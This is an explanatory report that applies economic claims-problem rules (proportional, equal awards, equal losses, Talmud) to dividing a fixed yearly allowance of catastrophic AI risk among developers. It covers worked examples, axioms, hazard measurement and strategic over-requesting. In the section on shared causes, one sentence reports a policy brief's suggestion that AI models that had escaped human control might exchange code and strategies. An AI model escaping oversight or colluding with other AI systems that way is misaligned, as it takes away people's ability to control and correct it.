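# Claims-problem rules for dividing a fixed catastrophic AI risk allowance

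## Competing requests for a fixed risk allowance

A claims problem, also called a bankruptcy problem, arises when requests add up to more than the amount available. In the textbook case, a firm owes its creditors more than its assets are worth, and a court has to decide how much of each debt to pay. Since the early 1980s, economists have developed many division rules for such problems and proved which rules have which properties. The same mathematics applies to any divisible good in short supply. Permission to create catastrophic risk by developing artificial intelligence is one such good, though nobody rations it yet.

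Suppose that a national or international authority fixes the total catastrophic risk that AI development may create in a year. A *risk allowance* is the amount of catastrophic risk that a claimant may create in a stated period, and the authority has a total of E to divide. One unit of risk is a yearly catastrophe hazard of 1 in 100,000. E is 80 units, so the authority accepts a yearly chance of catastrophe of about 4 in 5,000. Developer 1 requests 20 units, Developer 2 requests 60, and Developer 3 requests 120, which already exceeds E. Together the requests come to 200 units, or about 10 in 5,000.

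These figures are illustrative, chosen to make the arithmetic easy, and are not a proposal for an acceptable level of risk. Actual proposals can use very different figures. The economist Li Gan (2026) reports in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, suggests capping the existential risk that each frontier company may incur, for example at 1 percent a month. For a single company, that comes to 12,000 of the units used here over a year, or 150 times the total allowance for the three developers. The theory of claims problems takes E as given, so it cannot help decide which level is right.

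### The model

Write c_i for the request of claimant i, which the economic literature calls a claim, and C for the sum of all requests. A claims problem is then a list of requests together with an amount E that falls short of C. In the example C is 200, so the developers must between them go without 120 units. The award x_i is what claimant i receives. Thomson (2014), in *Axiomatic and game-theoretic analysis of bankruptcy and taxation problems*, sets three conditions on any list of awards:

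- No award is negative: x_i ≥ 0.
- No award exceeds the request: x_i ≤ c_i.
- The awards add up to the amount available: x_1 + … + x_n = E.

In a bankruptcy, all three conditions are nearly self-evident. Creditors should not have to pay in, none should collect more than they are owed, and money left in the estate would help no creditor. The third condition needs more defence for a risk allowance, because leaving part of the allowance unused benefits everyone a catastrophe would harm. The standard model nevertheless includes it.

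Many different divisions satisfy all three conditions. An authority could fill the smallest requests first and award 20, 60 and 0. It could give everything to the applicant with the largest request and award 0, 0 and 80. It could also grant 40 percent of each request and award 8, 24 and 48.

### Rules and axioms

A *rule* is a formula that gives one list of awards for every claims problem, whatever the number of claimants, their requests and the total available. Most of what follows concerns four rules. The proportional rule gives everyone the same fraction of their request. Constrained equal awards (CEA) gives everyone the same amount, except that no one gets more than they requested. Constrained equal losses (CEL) cuts every request by the same amount, but never below zero. The Talmud rule combines CEA and CEL, applying them to half of each request.

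An *axiom* is a property that a rule must have in every problem to which the axiom applies. Economists compare rules by their axioms because a single outcome reveals little about the rule that produced it. If the authority in the example had 100 units, the proportional rule and the Talmud rule would both award 10, 30 and 60. If it had 30, CEA and the Talmud rule would both award 10 to each developer. An observer who saw only one of these decisions could not tell which rule the authority was using, or predict what it would do the following year. Aumann and Maschler (1985), in *Game Theoretic Analysis of a Bankruptcy Problem from the Talmud*, make the same point about a court. Three creditors who have watched a judge divide one estate cannot accuse him of applying his rule inconsistently without knowing what he would have decided in other cases.

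A single list of awards doesn't show how the division would change if the total, the developers or their requests changed. This matters a good deal for a risk allowance, because the total may change from one period to the next and developers may enter or leave. A developer drafting its request will also want to know what it would get if it asked for 90 instead of 60.

Some theorems, which economists call characterizations, establish that only one rule satisfies a certain list of axioms. An authority that accepts the list must then accept the rule, and one that dislikes the rule must give up at least one axiom. This only helps if the authority reads the axioms closely, because some are more demanding than they look. Thomson's example is homogeneity, the requirement that multiplying all requests and the endowment by the same number should multiply all awards by that number. Thomson points out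 that this makes a high-stakes problem just a larger version of a low-stakes one, although some writers have taken it to mean only that the unit of measurement should not matter. That may be acceptable with money. With risk, if requests grew in proportion, a homogeneous rule would divide a yearly hazard of 8 percent in the same ratios as the example's hazard of 0.08 percent, and an authority might reasonably want to treat the two differently.

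Nearly everyone accepts two axioms. *Equal treatment of equals* requires that claimants with equal requests receive equal awards. *Order preservation*, which Aumann and Maschler introduced, is stronger. It requires that a claimant with a larger request receive at least as much as one with a smaller request, and also lose at least as much, where the loss is the request minus the award.

In the example, the list 20, 60, 0 fails the first part of order preservation because the developer with the largest request receives the least. The list 0, 0, 80 passes the first part but fails the second, because Developer 2 loses 60 units while Developer 3, who asked for twice as much, loses only 40. The list 8, 24, 48 passes both, with losses of 12, 36 and 72. Order preservation here requires that Developer 2 get at least as much as Developer 1 but at most 40 units more, and that Developer 3 get at least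 as much as Developer 2 but at most 60 units more. It also implies equal treatment of equals, because when two requests are the same, neither award may exceed the other.

All four rules satisfy order preservation. Once the requests and the total are fixed, each rule sets every claimant's award from a single schedule based on request size. Along that schedule, each extra unit of request adds between zero and one unit to the award, so neither awards nor losses fall as requests get larger. The axiom therefore excludes queues and favourites, but it cannot help an authority choose among the four rules. It also compares different claimants within one problem, so it does not determine what happens when one developer changes its own request.

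### Where the theory comes from

The puzzle that started the field is about two thousand years old. In a passage of the Mishna, the legal core of the Talmud, a man dies owing his three wives 100, 200 and 300 under their marriage contracts, and his estate is too small to pay them all. The passage gives the division for three sizes of estate.

| Estate | Creditor with a debt of 100 | Creditor with a debt of 200 | Creditor with a debt of 300 |
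|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 33⅓ | 33⅓ | 33⅓ |
| 200 | 50 | 75 | 75 |
| 300 | 50 | 100 | 150 |

The first row looks like equal division and the last like proportional division, but the middle row fits neither. Aumann and Maschler recount that many authorities rejected the passage, others attributed the figures to special circumstances that the text leaves out, and one modern scholar suspected a copying error.

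Aumann and Maschler found one rule that generates all three rows. They first noticed that the figures match the nucleolus, a solution concept from game theory that minimizes the greatest dissatisfaction of any coalition, and later found justifications that the sages themselves could have used. One starts from another passage in the Mishna, in which two people hold a garment, one claiming all of it and the other half. The first receives three quarters and the second one quarter, because the second concedes half the garment and they split the disputed half equally. Any two creditors in the table divide their joint award in the same way. With an estate of 200, the creditors owed 100 and 200 receive 125 between them. The smaller creditor can claim only 100 of that and so concedes 25 to the larger. They split the other 100 equally, so they receive 50 and 75.

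The modern model is slightly older than this solution. It first appeared in O'Neill (1980), *A Problem of Rights Arbitration from the Talmud*, a Northwestern University discussion paper that was published in a journal in 1982. Thomson dates the start of serious formal study to the 1982 article, but he credits the proportional rule to Aristotle, and CEA and CEL to Maimonides in the twelfth century. Thomson has also done the most to organize the field, with a survey in 2003, an update in *Mathematical Social Sciences* in 2015, and the book *How to Divide When There Isn't Enough* (2019). The book distinguishes three approaches. The direct approach proposes formulas and studies them, the axiomatic approach starts with properties, and the game-theoretic approach turns the problem into a game and applies a solution from game theory, as Aumann and Maschler did.

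### Risk limits in AI today

AI governance has no equivalent of E yet. Developers set their own limits. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by the AI evaluation organisation METR, counts twelve companies with published policies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta. The policies centre on capability thresholds, such as a model's ability to help someone develop a biological weapon. A threshold marks the point at which a company promises extra tests or safeguards. It does not specify how much risk the company, or the industry as a whole, may create.

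The policies also contain little that could serve as a request, since a developer that has never quantified its own risk has no basis for asking for 60 units of it. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored developers on how well they define the risk they are prepared to tolerate. Almost all scored below 10 percent, with Meta the highest at 22, and none expressed its tolerance as severity multiplied by probability. In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* noted that leading companies had published fuller frameworks, but that these still sometimes lacked quantitative thresholds and genuinely independent audits.

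Some proposals include numbers but do not set a total for companies to share. The AI Futures Project's cap applies to each company separately, so ten companies at the cap would create ten times the hazard of one, and no company's allowance would depend on another's. *CENTRY* (2026), a method for monitoring AI risk, does have a fixed "risk budget" with parts that add up, but the parts are the datasets, hardware and models inside an AI system, which do not compete for a budget as firms do.

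There is still an argument for a shared total. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models laboratories that race for commercial leadership under a common risk of catastrophe. Each gains from arriving earlier and bears only part of the hazard that its speed adds, so each goes faster than would be best for the group. A fixed allowance could be one way to address that externality. Current policy does not include one. Gan observes that the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of September 2026, an agreement between the US president and large technology companies, provides for safety audits but does not limit speed.

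*Carbon Budgets & Large-Scale Allocation*, an undated online guide from Delegation Risk Framework, comes closest to a scheme for dividing a total. It recommends that policymakers first define an acceptable total of AI risk and then allocate it to sectors, organisations and individual systems, as governments do with carbon. The methods it lists include auctions, equal shares, allocation by safety capability and grandfathering, under which an organisation with 20 percent of deployed AI compute would receive 20 percent of the budget. It does not list claims rules, and searches of preprints and the web in late 2026 found no published work that applies them to AI risk. Using the theory to divide an allowance among Developers 1, 2 and 3 therefore applies it to a new subject. The theorems hold for any claims problem, but whether AI risk can suitably be treated as one is a matter of judgment.

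Grandfathering is the proportional rule applied to past deployment instead of requests. Past deployment is already on record when the authority divides the budget, whereas each developer chooses how much to request.

### When claimants write their own claims

The standard theory assumes that, as Aumann and Maschler write of bankruptcy, "all claims are definitely valid" and there is only too little money to pay them. A creditor owed 300 has a contract to prove it and cannot raise the claim to 600 on learning that the estate is small. Aumann and Maschler contrast this with the contested garment, where the two claims cannot both be justified, and report that some authorities therefore thought the garment case irrelevant to bankruptcy. Requests for a risk allowance fit neither case, because they are statements about plans, and all of them may be honest or all padded. Economists have begun to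 study the general problem. *Bankruptcy Rules for Strategic Agents* (2026) extends the standard model to claimants who report their claims strategically.

Even equal treatment of equals, the mildest axiom, has a different effect under these conditions. Suppose Developer 2 raises its request from 60 to 120 without changing its models or plans. Its request now matches Developer 3's, so the axiom requires the authority to give both the same award under any of the four rules, even though their needs may differ.

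The authority would like to know each developer's *true need*, the allowance that its planned activity requires after reasonable safety measures. An *inflated request* is one above the amount that the claimant needs or could justify. The authority cannot tell from the requests of 20, 60 and 120 whether any of them is inflated, or even whether the allowance is too small. If the true needs were 20, 25 and 35, the allowance of 80 would cover them exactly, and the apparent shortage of 120 units would be due entirely to inflated requests.

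## Measuring the allowance and the requests

Comparing the sum of the developers' needs with 80 assumes that risks add up the way debts do. Three debts of $20 come to $60 no matter who owes them or why. Claims rules need a quantity that adds up like this, but chances of catastrophe do so only under certain conditions.

### When risk adds up

Suppose that the developers' activities are independent, so that a catastrophe at one developer makes a catastrophe at another neither more nor less likely. The chance of a year without any catastrophe is then the product of the developers' separate chances of not causing one. If p_i is the probability that developer i causes a catastrophe during the year, and P is the probability that at least one developer does, then

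1 − P = (1 − p_1)(1 − p_2)(1 − p_3).

Logarithms turn products into sums, so the *hazard*, h = −ln(1 − p), is additive, where ln is the natural logarithm. The total hazard is exactly h_1 + h_2 + h_3, which is why the units in the example measure hazard. Hazard also adds up over time, so two years at 80 units each come to 160.

At low risk, the difference between hazard and probability hardly matters. An authority that read awards of 8, 24 and 48 units as probabilities of 0.008, 0.024 and 0.048 percent would calculate a total of 0.08 percent. The true total is 0.07998 percent, so the error is less than a fiftieth of a unit.

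The gap is easier to see if the authority accepts a yearly chance of 10 percent, which is a hazard of 0.1054. Dividing that hazard equally among three developers gives each 0.0351, or a probability of 3.45 percent. Dividing the 10 percent itself by three gives each only 3.33 percent, and the combined risk is then 9.67 percent. The AI Futures Project's suggested cap of 1 percent a month is about 12,060 units a year, or a yearly probability of 11.4 percent.

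When requests are large, the choice of unit also affects how the allowance is divided. A developer that requests a 50 percent chance of catastrophe asks for five times as much probability as one that requests 10 percent, but 6.6 times as much hazard. The proportional rule would therefore give it a larger share if the authority measured requests in hazard rather than in probability.

Adding probabilities is sometimes right, though. If each developer can cause at most one catastrophe, the sum of the probabilities is the expected number of catastrophes, however the events are related. An authority that considers two catastrophes twice as bad as one may want to limit that number, and should then give each developer 3.33 percent. If the catastrophe is human extinction, it can happen only once, so the authority should limit P instead.

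### Shared causes and interactions

Independence is a strong assumption. Developers may all rely on the same safety technique, for instance, and a single flaw in it could cause several catastrophes at once. Whatever the correlation, P cannot exceed the sum of the separate probabilities or fall below the largest of them. Awards of 8, 24 and 48 units therefore create a total risk between 48 and 80 units. The total is 48 if Developer 3 causes a catastrophe whenever Developer 1 or 2 does.

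An authority that adds up the awards will err on the side of caution and award less than it could. In the extreme case just described, it could award 20, 60 and 80 units and stay within its allowance of 80, because the combined risk would equal the largest award instead of the sum. Developers 1 and 2 would get everything they requested. Very little would be left to divide, so claims rules would be the wrong tool.

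Dividing the allowance in hazard units protects less against unknown correlations than dividing it in probabilities. If three developers each have a 3.45 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, and no two of the catastrophes can happen together, the total risk is 10.35 percent, which exceeds the 10 percent limit. An authority that knows nothing about the correlations can be sure of staying within the limit only if it divides probability and gives each developer 3.33 percent.

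All of this takes each developer's own probability as given, which is harder to do when that probability depends on what other developers do. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, a policy brief from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), discuss a terrorist who wants a model's help with a biological weapon. If one suitable model is already available, a second may add little risk, but only if the terrorist knows about the first model, can easily switch to it and would gain nothing from using both. Williams and colleagues think it likely that two models would sometimes complement each other. They also suggest that several models that had escaped human control might exchange code and strategies, making them more dangerous together than separately.

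Suppose Developers 2 and 3 plan to release similar models, either of which would create 60 units of risk on its own, and the second release would add nothing to the first. Developer 2's request could reasonably be 60 units, or zero if Developer 3 releases its model anyway. If the models instead complement each other, the request could be more than 60. A claims problem can't represent a request like this, because each c_i has to be a single number fixed before the division.

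Companies already reason about risk in a way that could produce such requests. *Marginal risk* is the difference a model makes to risk relative to some baseline, and Williams and colleagues found that by October 2025 at least six companies had policies that considered marginal risk relative to competitors' models. For example, Anthropic's policy at the time allowed the company to lower its safeguards if a competitor passed a capability threshold without equivalent safeguards, on the grounds that Anthropic would then add little to the risk.

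Marginal risks measured this way do not add up to the total risk. In the example, Developers 2 and 3 can each truthfully report that their release adds nothing to the risk from the other's. Their requests total zero, but the two releases together create 60 units of risk. With complementary models, the requests exceed the total risk. If each model is harmless alone but the pair creates 50 units, each developer has a marginal risk of 50 and the requests total 100.

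An authority could avoid this by measuring every request against the same baseline, such as a world without any of the planned projects, and then dividing responsibility for the joint risk. The Shapley value, a method from game theory, averages the risk each developer adds over all the orders in which the developers could arrive. It would assign 30 units to each of the two developers with similar models, and all the developers' shares would add up to the joint risk. But if Developer 3 withdrew, Developer 2's share would return to 60 units even though its project hadn't changed.

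### Requests without numbers

Even without interactions, developers would struggle to quantify their requests, because they currently describe their risk in words. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, the company assessed an earlier model, Claude Fable 5, as posing "very low alignment risk" and found no new concerning alignment properties in Opus 5. Alignment risk is roughly the risk that a model acts on goals its developers did not intend. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic also rated the risk very low, though higher than for previous Sonnet models. For Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic rated the overall sabotage risk "very low but not negligible". These ratings allow some ranking of models, but they don't show whether a model needs 2 units of the allowance or 20.

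Williams and colleagues point out that numbers are lacking for good reason, because catastrophic outcomes are rare, depend on context and leave little empirical evidence for estimating their probability. Comparisons with a baseline can still be meaningful when the absolute probability is uncertain, so companies measure a model against human performance, an earlier model or the tools available in a given year. Even these judgments can be difficult. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards while it was still working out whether the model had passed the threshold that required them.

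An authority could assign a number to each label, say 10 units for "very low" and 50 for "low". All developers with the same label would then have equal requests, and equal treatment would require equal awards, even if one of them was known to be riskier. The division would also depend heavily on the numbers chosen. If there were one developer at each level, the proportional rule would give the very-low-risk developer a sixth of a scarce allowance. If the authority set "low" at 100 units instead, that share would drop to an eleventh, even though neither developer had changed.

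Relative measurements are more useful for the proportional rule than for the other three. If experts agree that Developer 2's plans are three times as risky as Developer 1's and half as risky as Developer 3's, the proportional rule awards the three developers 8, 24 and 48 of the 80 units, without anyone knowing the size of any request. CEA, CEL and the Talmud rule need the requests in the same units as the total, because they compare the two or subtract one from the other. Even under the proportional rule, the authority can't tell from ratios alone whether the requests total more than 80, or whether Developer 2 later keeps within its 24 units.

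Rules also differ in how much an honest error in a claim changes the awards. Suppose Developer 2's best estimate is 60 units, but the true figure could be anywhere from 30 to 120. Depending on which number it submits, the proportional rule awards it between 14 and 37 units, and the other two developers gain or lose the difference. CEA awards it 30 units in every case, because Developer 1 receives its full 20 and Developers 2 and 3 split the remaining 60 equally. Thomson describes extensions of the standard model in which each claim is an interval, including some in which the endowment is also uncertain. These would suit a numerical range such as 30 to 120 units better than a verbal estimate such as "very low".

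No division rule can correct errors in measuring the risk developers create with their awards. If all three underestimate their hazard by a factor of ten, awards of 80 units will create 800 units of risk. Audits and evidence requirements could reduce such errors, at some cost.

### Whether to award the whole allowance

*Balance* is Thomson's name for the condition that awards add up to exactly E. The obvious objection to it is that unused risk allowance makes people safer. If the authority awards only 60 of its 80 units, and the developers comply, the yearly chance of catastrophe falls by about 20 in 100,000.

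The strength of this objection depends on how the authority chose E. It may have weighed the benefits of AI development against the risk and concluded that the 80th unit was only just worth accepting. Holding back 20 units would then sacrifice benefits that the authority considers worth more than the added safety. If 80 is instead the most risk that the public will tolerate, the authority has no such reason to use all of it.

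Balance is harder to defend when developers set their own requests. Suppose the true needs are 20, 25 and 20 units, 65 in total, while the requests are still 20, 60 and 120. The authority sees a severe shortage and must award all 80 units to satisfy balance. At least 15 units will go to developers that don't need them, and a developer with spare units can use them by dropping a safeguard.

Some economists have dropped the condition that awards must add up to the total. *The Division Problem under Constraints* (Bergantiños, Massó and Neme, 2013) describes earlier work by Özgür Kıbrıs that lets them add up to less. Kıbrıs assumed free disposal, which means that leaving some of the good unused does no harm. Leaving some of a risk allowance unused is better than harmless, because it benefits people who are not claimants.

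If the authority drops balance without replacing it, however, the axioms restrict the choice of rule much less. Estañ, Llorca and colleagues (2021), in *On the Difficulty of Budget Allocation in Claims Problems with Indivisible Items*, define a null rule that awards nothing to anyone. They call it pointless in practice, but for a risk allowance it would amount to a moratorium. The null rule treats equals equally and satisfies order preservation, because every award is zero and every loss equals the request. An authority that wanted some development to continue would need another axiom to exclude the null rule.

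A simpler solution is to set a reserve before looking at the requests and apply the rule to the rest. With 10 units in reserve, the proportional rule divides the remaining 70 into awards of 7, 21 and 42. The standard theorems then hold for those 70 units. They may not hold if the reserve depends on the requests, because a developer that changes its request could change the amount available for everyone.

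### Projects that need a minimum allowance

A developer that receives 40 percent of the allowance it requested may be unable to run its project at all, whereas a creditor with a claim of $100 can always use $40. Suppose the projects of Developers 1, 2 and 3 need at least 10, 50 and 100 units. The proportional awards of 8, 24 and 48 would all be too small, so the authority would hand out its entire allowance without permitting a single project, unless the developers could redesign theirs.

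Manjunath's *When too little is as good as nothing at all* (2012) studies claimants for whom any amount below a personal threshold is worth no more than receiving nothing. Bergantiños and colleagues instead build the minimum into the rule, which requires each award to be either zero or between the claimant's lower and upper limits. The rule first selects a group of claimants who can use exactly the amount available, then divides that amount among them as equally as their limits allow.

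In the example, the upper limits are the requests of 20, 60 and 120. Developer 3 needs more than the whole allowance, so no group can include it. Neither Developer 1 nor Developer 2 could use all 80 units alone. The only possible group is therefore Developers 1 and 2, who receive 20 and 60, while Developer 3 receives 0. This division fails order preservation in the original claims problem because Developer 3 has the largest request but receives the least. Bergantiños and colleagues require equal treatment only among the selected participants, so two identical developers could also receive different awards if the rule selected only one of them.

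Thomson explains that equal treatment of equals can be impossible when a good comes only in whole units. For example, two claimants with equal claims cannot share three units equally. The usual substitute for equal treatment allows their awards to differ by one unit. An "up" rule hands out units one by one, each time to the claimant ranked most deserving based on what they are still owed. A "down" rule starts from full awards and takes units away.

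Rules can also use lotteries. Suppose the authority issues risk in blocks of 20 units. It then has four blocks, and Developers 1, 2 and 3 request one, three and six. Exactly proportional awards would be 0.4, 1.2 and 2.4 blocks. The authority could award zero, one and two blocks outright, then draw lots for the fourth, with chances of 40, 20 and 40 percent. Each developer's expected award would then be proportional to its request. Blocks of equal size still don't guarantee that a project reaches its minimum, since Developer 3 needs 100 units and would receive at most 60.

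Estañ and colleagues' model comes closer to a choice among whole projects. The budget is divisible, but claimants ask for indivisible items with different prices, as when a health authority buys beds and ventilators for several hospitals. In the AI case, the items would be projects, and each project's hazard would take the place of its price. Estañ and colleagues allow part of the budget to remain unspent, because some problems have no solution otherwise, but they also consider a requirement of *non-wastefulness*, under which as little as possible is left over. Finding such an allocation is a version of the knapsack problem, in which a bag of limited capacity must be filled as fully as possible. This problem is hard to compute when there are many items.

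Estañ and colleagues prove that no rule in this model can at once be non-wasteful, treat equal claims as equally as whole items allow, and be immune to claimants merging or splitting their claims. The three properties are compatible in the standard model. An authority dividing risk might willingly give up non-wastefulness, since unspent risk is added safety. But the rule they use to show that the other two properties are compatible is the null rule, which gives every claimant nothing. They also report that the conflict remains if non-wastefulness is replaced with Pareto efficiency, the requirement that no claimant could get more without another getting less.

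Minimum allowances also give developers a second number to report, which they could exaggerate. Bergantiños and colleagues assume that the limits are objective and verifiable. They report from their earlier work that when the limits are private, it is too demanding to require a rule that makes truthful reporting everyone's best strategy. Suppose that two developers could each use up to 80 units and neither has a minimum. An equal division of 80 units gives them 40 each. If one falsely claims that its project needs at least 60, and the authority believes it, that developer gets 60 and the other gets 20.

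## How the four rules divide the same allowance

The rest of this report assumes that each request is a single number of hazard units, that a developer can use any award up to its request, and that the authority hands out all of E. Under each of the four rules, a developer's award then depends only on its own request and one number common to all developers. The authority adjusts this number until the awards add up to E and then publishes it, so every developer can calculate its own award without seeing anyone else's request. Thomson counts all four among the parametric rules, a family with roughly this feature that the economist Peyton Young introduced in 1987.

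### Formulas and procedures

The proportional rule multiplies every request by the same fraction λ, so x_i = λc_i. The awards add up to the allowance only when λ = E/C. With 80 units available and 200 requested, λ is 0.4 and the awards are 8, 24 and 48. With 140 units available, λ is 0.7 and the awards are 14, 42 and 84.

CEA sets a common ceiling λ, so x_i = min(c_i, λ). To find the ceiling, imagine the total growing from zero. All developers receive equal amounts until the one with the smallest request has received it in full and drops out. The others keep sharing equally until the next one drops out, and so on. In the example, the first 60 units give each developer 20, which is Developer 1's full request. Developers 2 and 3 split the last 20 units, so the ceiling is 30 and the awards are 20, 30 and 30. If E is 140, they split the last 80 units and the awards are 20, 60 and 60.

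CEL cuts every request by the same amount, μ, but never below zero, so x_i = max(c_i − μ, 0). The procedure runs in the other direction, starting from a total of 200 units, at which nobody loses anything. As the total falls, everyone loses equal amounts until the developer with the smallest request has nothing left. The others then bear all further cuts. At E = 80, the developers must lose 120 units in total. An equal cut would take 40 from each, but Developer 1 has only 20 to lose. Developers 2 and 3 therefore lose 50 each, and the awards are 0, 10 and 70. At E = 140, the shortfall is 60 units, so each developer loses 20. This is Developer 1's entire request, and the awards are 0, 40 and 100.

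The Talmud rule has one formula for totals up to half of all requests and another for larger totals:

- If E ≤ C/2, then x_i = min(c_i/2, λ).
- If E ≥ C/2, then x_i = max(c_i/2, c_i − μ).

The half-requests in the example are 10, 30 and 60, which add up to 100. An allowance of 80 is less than that, so the authority applies CEA to the half-requests. Developers 1 and 2 receive their full half-requests of 10 and 30, and Developer 3 receives the remaining 40 units.

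An allowance of 140 covers half of everyone's request and leaves 40 units. The authority divides these 40 by applying CEL to the other halves, which are again 10, 30 and 60. The shortfall is 60 units, and an equal cut of 20 would be more than Developer 1's 10, so Developer 1 gets nothing more. Developers 2 and 3 bear the other 50 units of the shortfall, 25 each. They receive 5 and 35 on top of their first halves, so the final awards are 10, 35 and 95.

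| Rule | Awards to Developers 1, 2 and 3 when E = 80 | Awards when E = 140 |
|---|---|---|
| Proportional | 8, 24, 48 | 14, 42, 84 |
| CEA | 20, 30, 30 | 20, 60, 60 |
| CEL | 0, 10, 70 | 0, 40, 100 |
| Talmud | 10, 30, 40 | 10, 35, 95 |

With the same three requests and 80 units to divide, Developer 1 can receive from 0 to 20 units and Developer 3 from 30 to 70, depending on the rule. The public is exposed to 80 units of hazard under every rule, provided that the developers use their full awards and their hazards are additive.

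The rules differ most in how they treat the smallest request. CEA grants Developer 1 its full 20 units once the total reaches 60. CEL gives it nothing until the total passes 140, which is 70 percent of the units requested. Under the Talmud rule, Developer 1 receives 10 units, half its request, at every total from 30 to 170. It receives more only after the other two developers' losses have also fallen to 10 units.

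### The contested garment rule

The Talmud rule's two formulas are easier to understand with only two claimants, when the rule is the same as the *contested garment rule*, the Mishna's method of conceding whatever one does not claim and halving the rest. Thomson calls it concede-and-divide. Claimant 2 concedes E − c_2 if that is positive and nothing otherwise, so claimant 1 receives

x_1 = max(E − c_2, 0) + ½[E − max(E − c_1, 0) − max(E − c_2, 0)].

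Suppose Developers 2 and 3 are the only applicants, with requests of 60 and 120. If 80 units are available, Developer 2 concedes 20, and Developer 3, which requested more than is available, concedes nothing. They split the disputed 60 equally, so Developer 2 gets 30 and Developer 3 gets 50. If 140 units are available, Developer 2 concedes 80 and Developer 3 concedes 20. They split the disputed 40 equally, so Developer 2 gets 40 in total and Developer 3 gets 100.

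As the total grows, the two developers share the first 60 units equally, which gives Developer 2 half of its request. Developer 2 concedes every unit between 60 and 120, so Developer 3 receives them all. Above 120, they share equally again. The Talmud rule extends this pattern to any number of claimants and is the only consistent rule that does so. In the three-developer example, Developer 1 stops receiving units when it has half of its request, and Developer 2 later stops at half of its own. As the total keeps growing, Developer 2 starts receiving units again first, followed by Developer 1.

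The two formulas meet at E = C/2, where both give everyone half of their request. Moreno-Ternero and Villar (2006), in *The TAL-family of rules for bankruptcy problems*, describe the principle behind the switch. Nobody gets more than half of their request if the allowance is less than half the sum of the requests, and nobody gets less than half if it is more.

In a bankruptcy, the debts fix the point at which the formula switches, but developers that set their own requests can move it. At E = 140, the allowance is above the midpoint of 100, and the three developers receive 10, 35 and 95. If Developer 3 raises its request from 120 to 220, the midpoint rises to 150 and the authority must use the formula for scarcity. The awards become 10, 30 and 100. Developer 2 now receives only half of its request, and Developer 3 gains the 5 units that Developer 2 loses.

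### Permitted risk and required reductions

An authority that divides 80 units of permitted risk among requests totaling 200 also divides 120 units of risk reduction. Each developer's loss is the amount by which it must reduce the risk it planned to create, so a rule for dividing the permitted risk is also a rule for dividing the losses, and vice versa.

Two rules are *dual* if one of them divides the losses in the way that the other divides awards. For any rule R, the dual rule awards claimant i

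c_i − R_i(c, C − E),

where R_i(c, C − E) is what R would award that claimant if the shortfall were the amount available. A rule is *self-dual* if it is its own dual. CEA and CEL are duals of each other, while the proportional and Talmud rules are self-dual. The example illustrates this because the shortfall is 120 when E is 80.

| Rule | Awards when E = 80 | Reductions when E = 80 | Awards when E = 120 |
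|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional | 8, 24, 48 | 12, 36, 72 | 12, 36, 72 |
| CEA | 20, 30, 30 | 0, 30, 90 | 20, 50, 50 |
| CEL | 0, 10, 70 | 20, 50, 50 | 0, 30, 90 |
| Talmud | 10, 30, 40 | 10, 30, 80 | 10, 30, 80 |

The last two columns match for the two self-dual rules. They are swapped between CEA and CEL, so the reductions under CEL equal what the awards under CEA would be if 120 units were divided.

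Two officials who both believe in treating developers equally could therefore recommend opposite rules. One sees the task as dividing permission equally and chooses CEA, under which Developer 3 makes 90 of the 120 units of reduction and Developer 1 makes none. The other sees it as dividing a burden equally and chooses CEL, under which Developer 1 gives up its entire request. A self-dual rule gives the same awards under either description of the task, so the authority doesn't have to choose between them.

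Losses are real reductions only if the requests reflect real plans. If Developer 3 needs just 70 units, its cut of 50 under CEL takes away nothing it needs, while Developer 1 may lose a project that needed all 20 of its units.

### Which division is most equal

Economists often use the *Lorenz criterion* to compare how equal divisions are, as they do with income distributions. By this criterion, one division is at least as equal as another with the same total if its smallest award is at least as large, its two smallest awards add up to at least as much, and so on through all the awards. If each division is ahead in some of these comparisons, the criterion does not rank them.

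At E = 80, the smallest award and the sum of the two smallest are 20 and 50 under CEA, 10 and 40 under the Talmud rule, 8 and 32 under the proportional rule, and 0 and 10 under CEL. The rules are listed from most to least equal. At E = 140, the figures are 20 and 80 for CEA, 14 and 56 for the proportional rule, 10 and 45 for the Talmud rule, and 0 and 40 for CEL, so the proportional rule is now more equal than the Talmud rule.

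*Lorenz comparisons of nine rules for the adjudication of conflicting claims* (Bosmans and Lauwers, 2007) proves that this happens in general. The Talmud rule is at least as equal as the proportional rule when E is below half the total requested, and the reverse holds when E is above half. At exactly half, the two rules give the same awards. The criterion therefore can't rank one rule as more equal than the other across all problems.

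Duality explains the reversal. The total hazard is fixed and each loss is the request minus the award, so a rule that gives more to developers with small requests also leaves them with smaller losses. More equal awards therefore go with less equal losses. At E = 80, the Talmud awards are more equal than the proportional awards, and the Talmud losses of 10, 30 and 80 are less equal than the proportional losses of 12, 36 and 72. Since both rules are self-dual, these losses are also the awards they would make from 120 units. In general, if one self-dual rule gives more equal awards than another at an allowance of E, the other must give more equal awards when the allowance is the sum of the requests minus E.

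Bosmans and Lauwers show that, whatever the total, CEA gives the most equal awards of any rule under which larger requests never receive less. Suppose another such rule gave the k smallest requests more in total than CEA does, and take the smallest k for which this is true. Claimant k must then receive more than under CEA, so CEA must have held it at the ceiling λ, below its full request. Under the other rule, claimant k and everyone with a larger request get more than λ. CEA gives none of them more than λ, so the other rule would hand out more than E, which is impossible. By duality, CEL gives the least equal awards, again for any total, of any rule that satisfies both parts of order preservation.

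Equal awards are different from equal reductions, and CEL does better if the authority cares about equal reductions. An official who asks for "the most equal rule" has not yet specified which of the two the rule should equalize.

The other five rules that Bosmans and Lauwers compare include the random arrival rule. O'Neill proposed it, and it resembles a licensing office that fills applications in full, in the order they arrive, until nothing is left. The rule averages the results over every possible order. With 80 units and three developers, there are six orders:

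| Order of arrival | Developer 1 | Developer 2 | Developer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 20 | 60 | 0 |
| 1, 3, 2 | 20 | 0 | 60 |
| 2, 1, 3 | 20 | 60 | 0 |
| 2, 3, 1 | 0 | 60 | 20 |
| 3, 1, 2 | 0 | 0 | 80 |
| 3, 2, 1 | 0 | 0 | 80 |
| Average | 10 | 30 | 40 |

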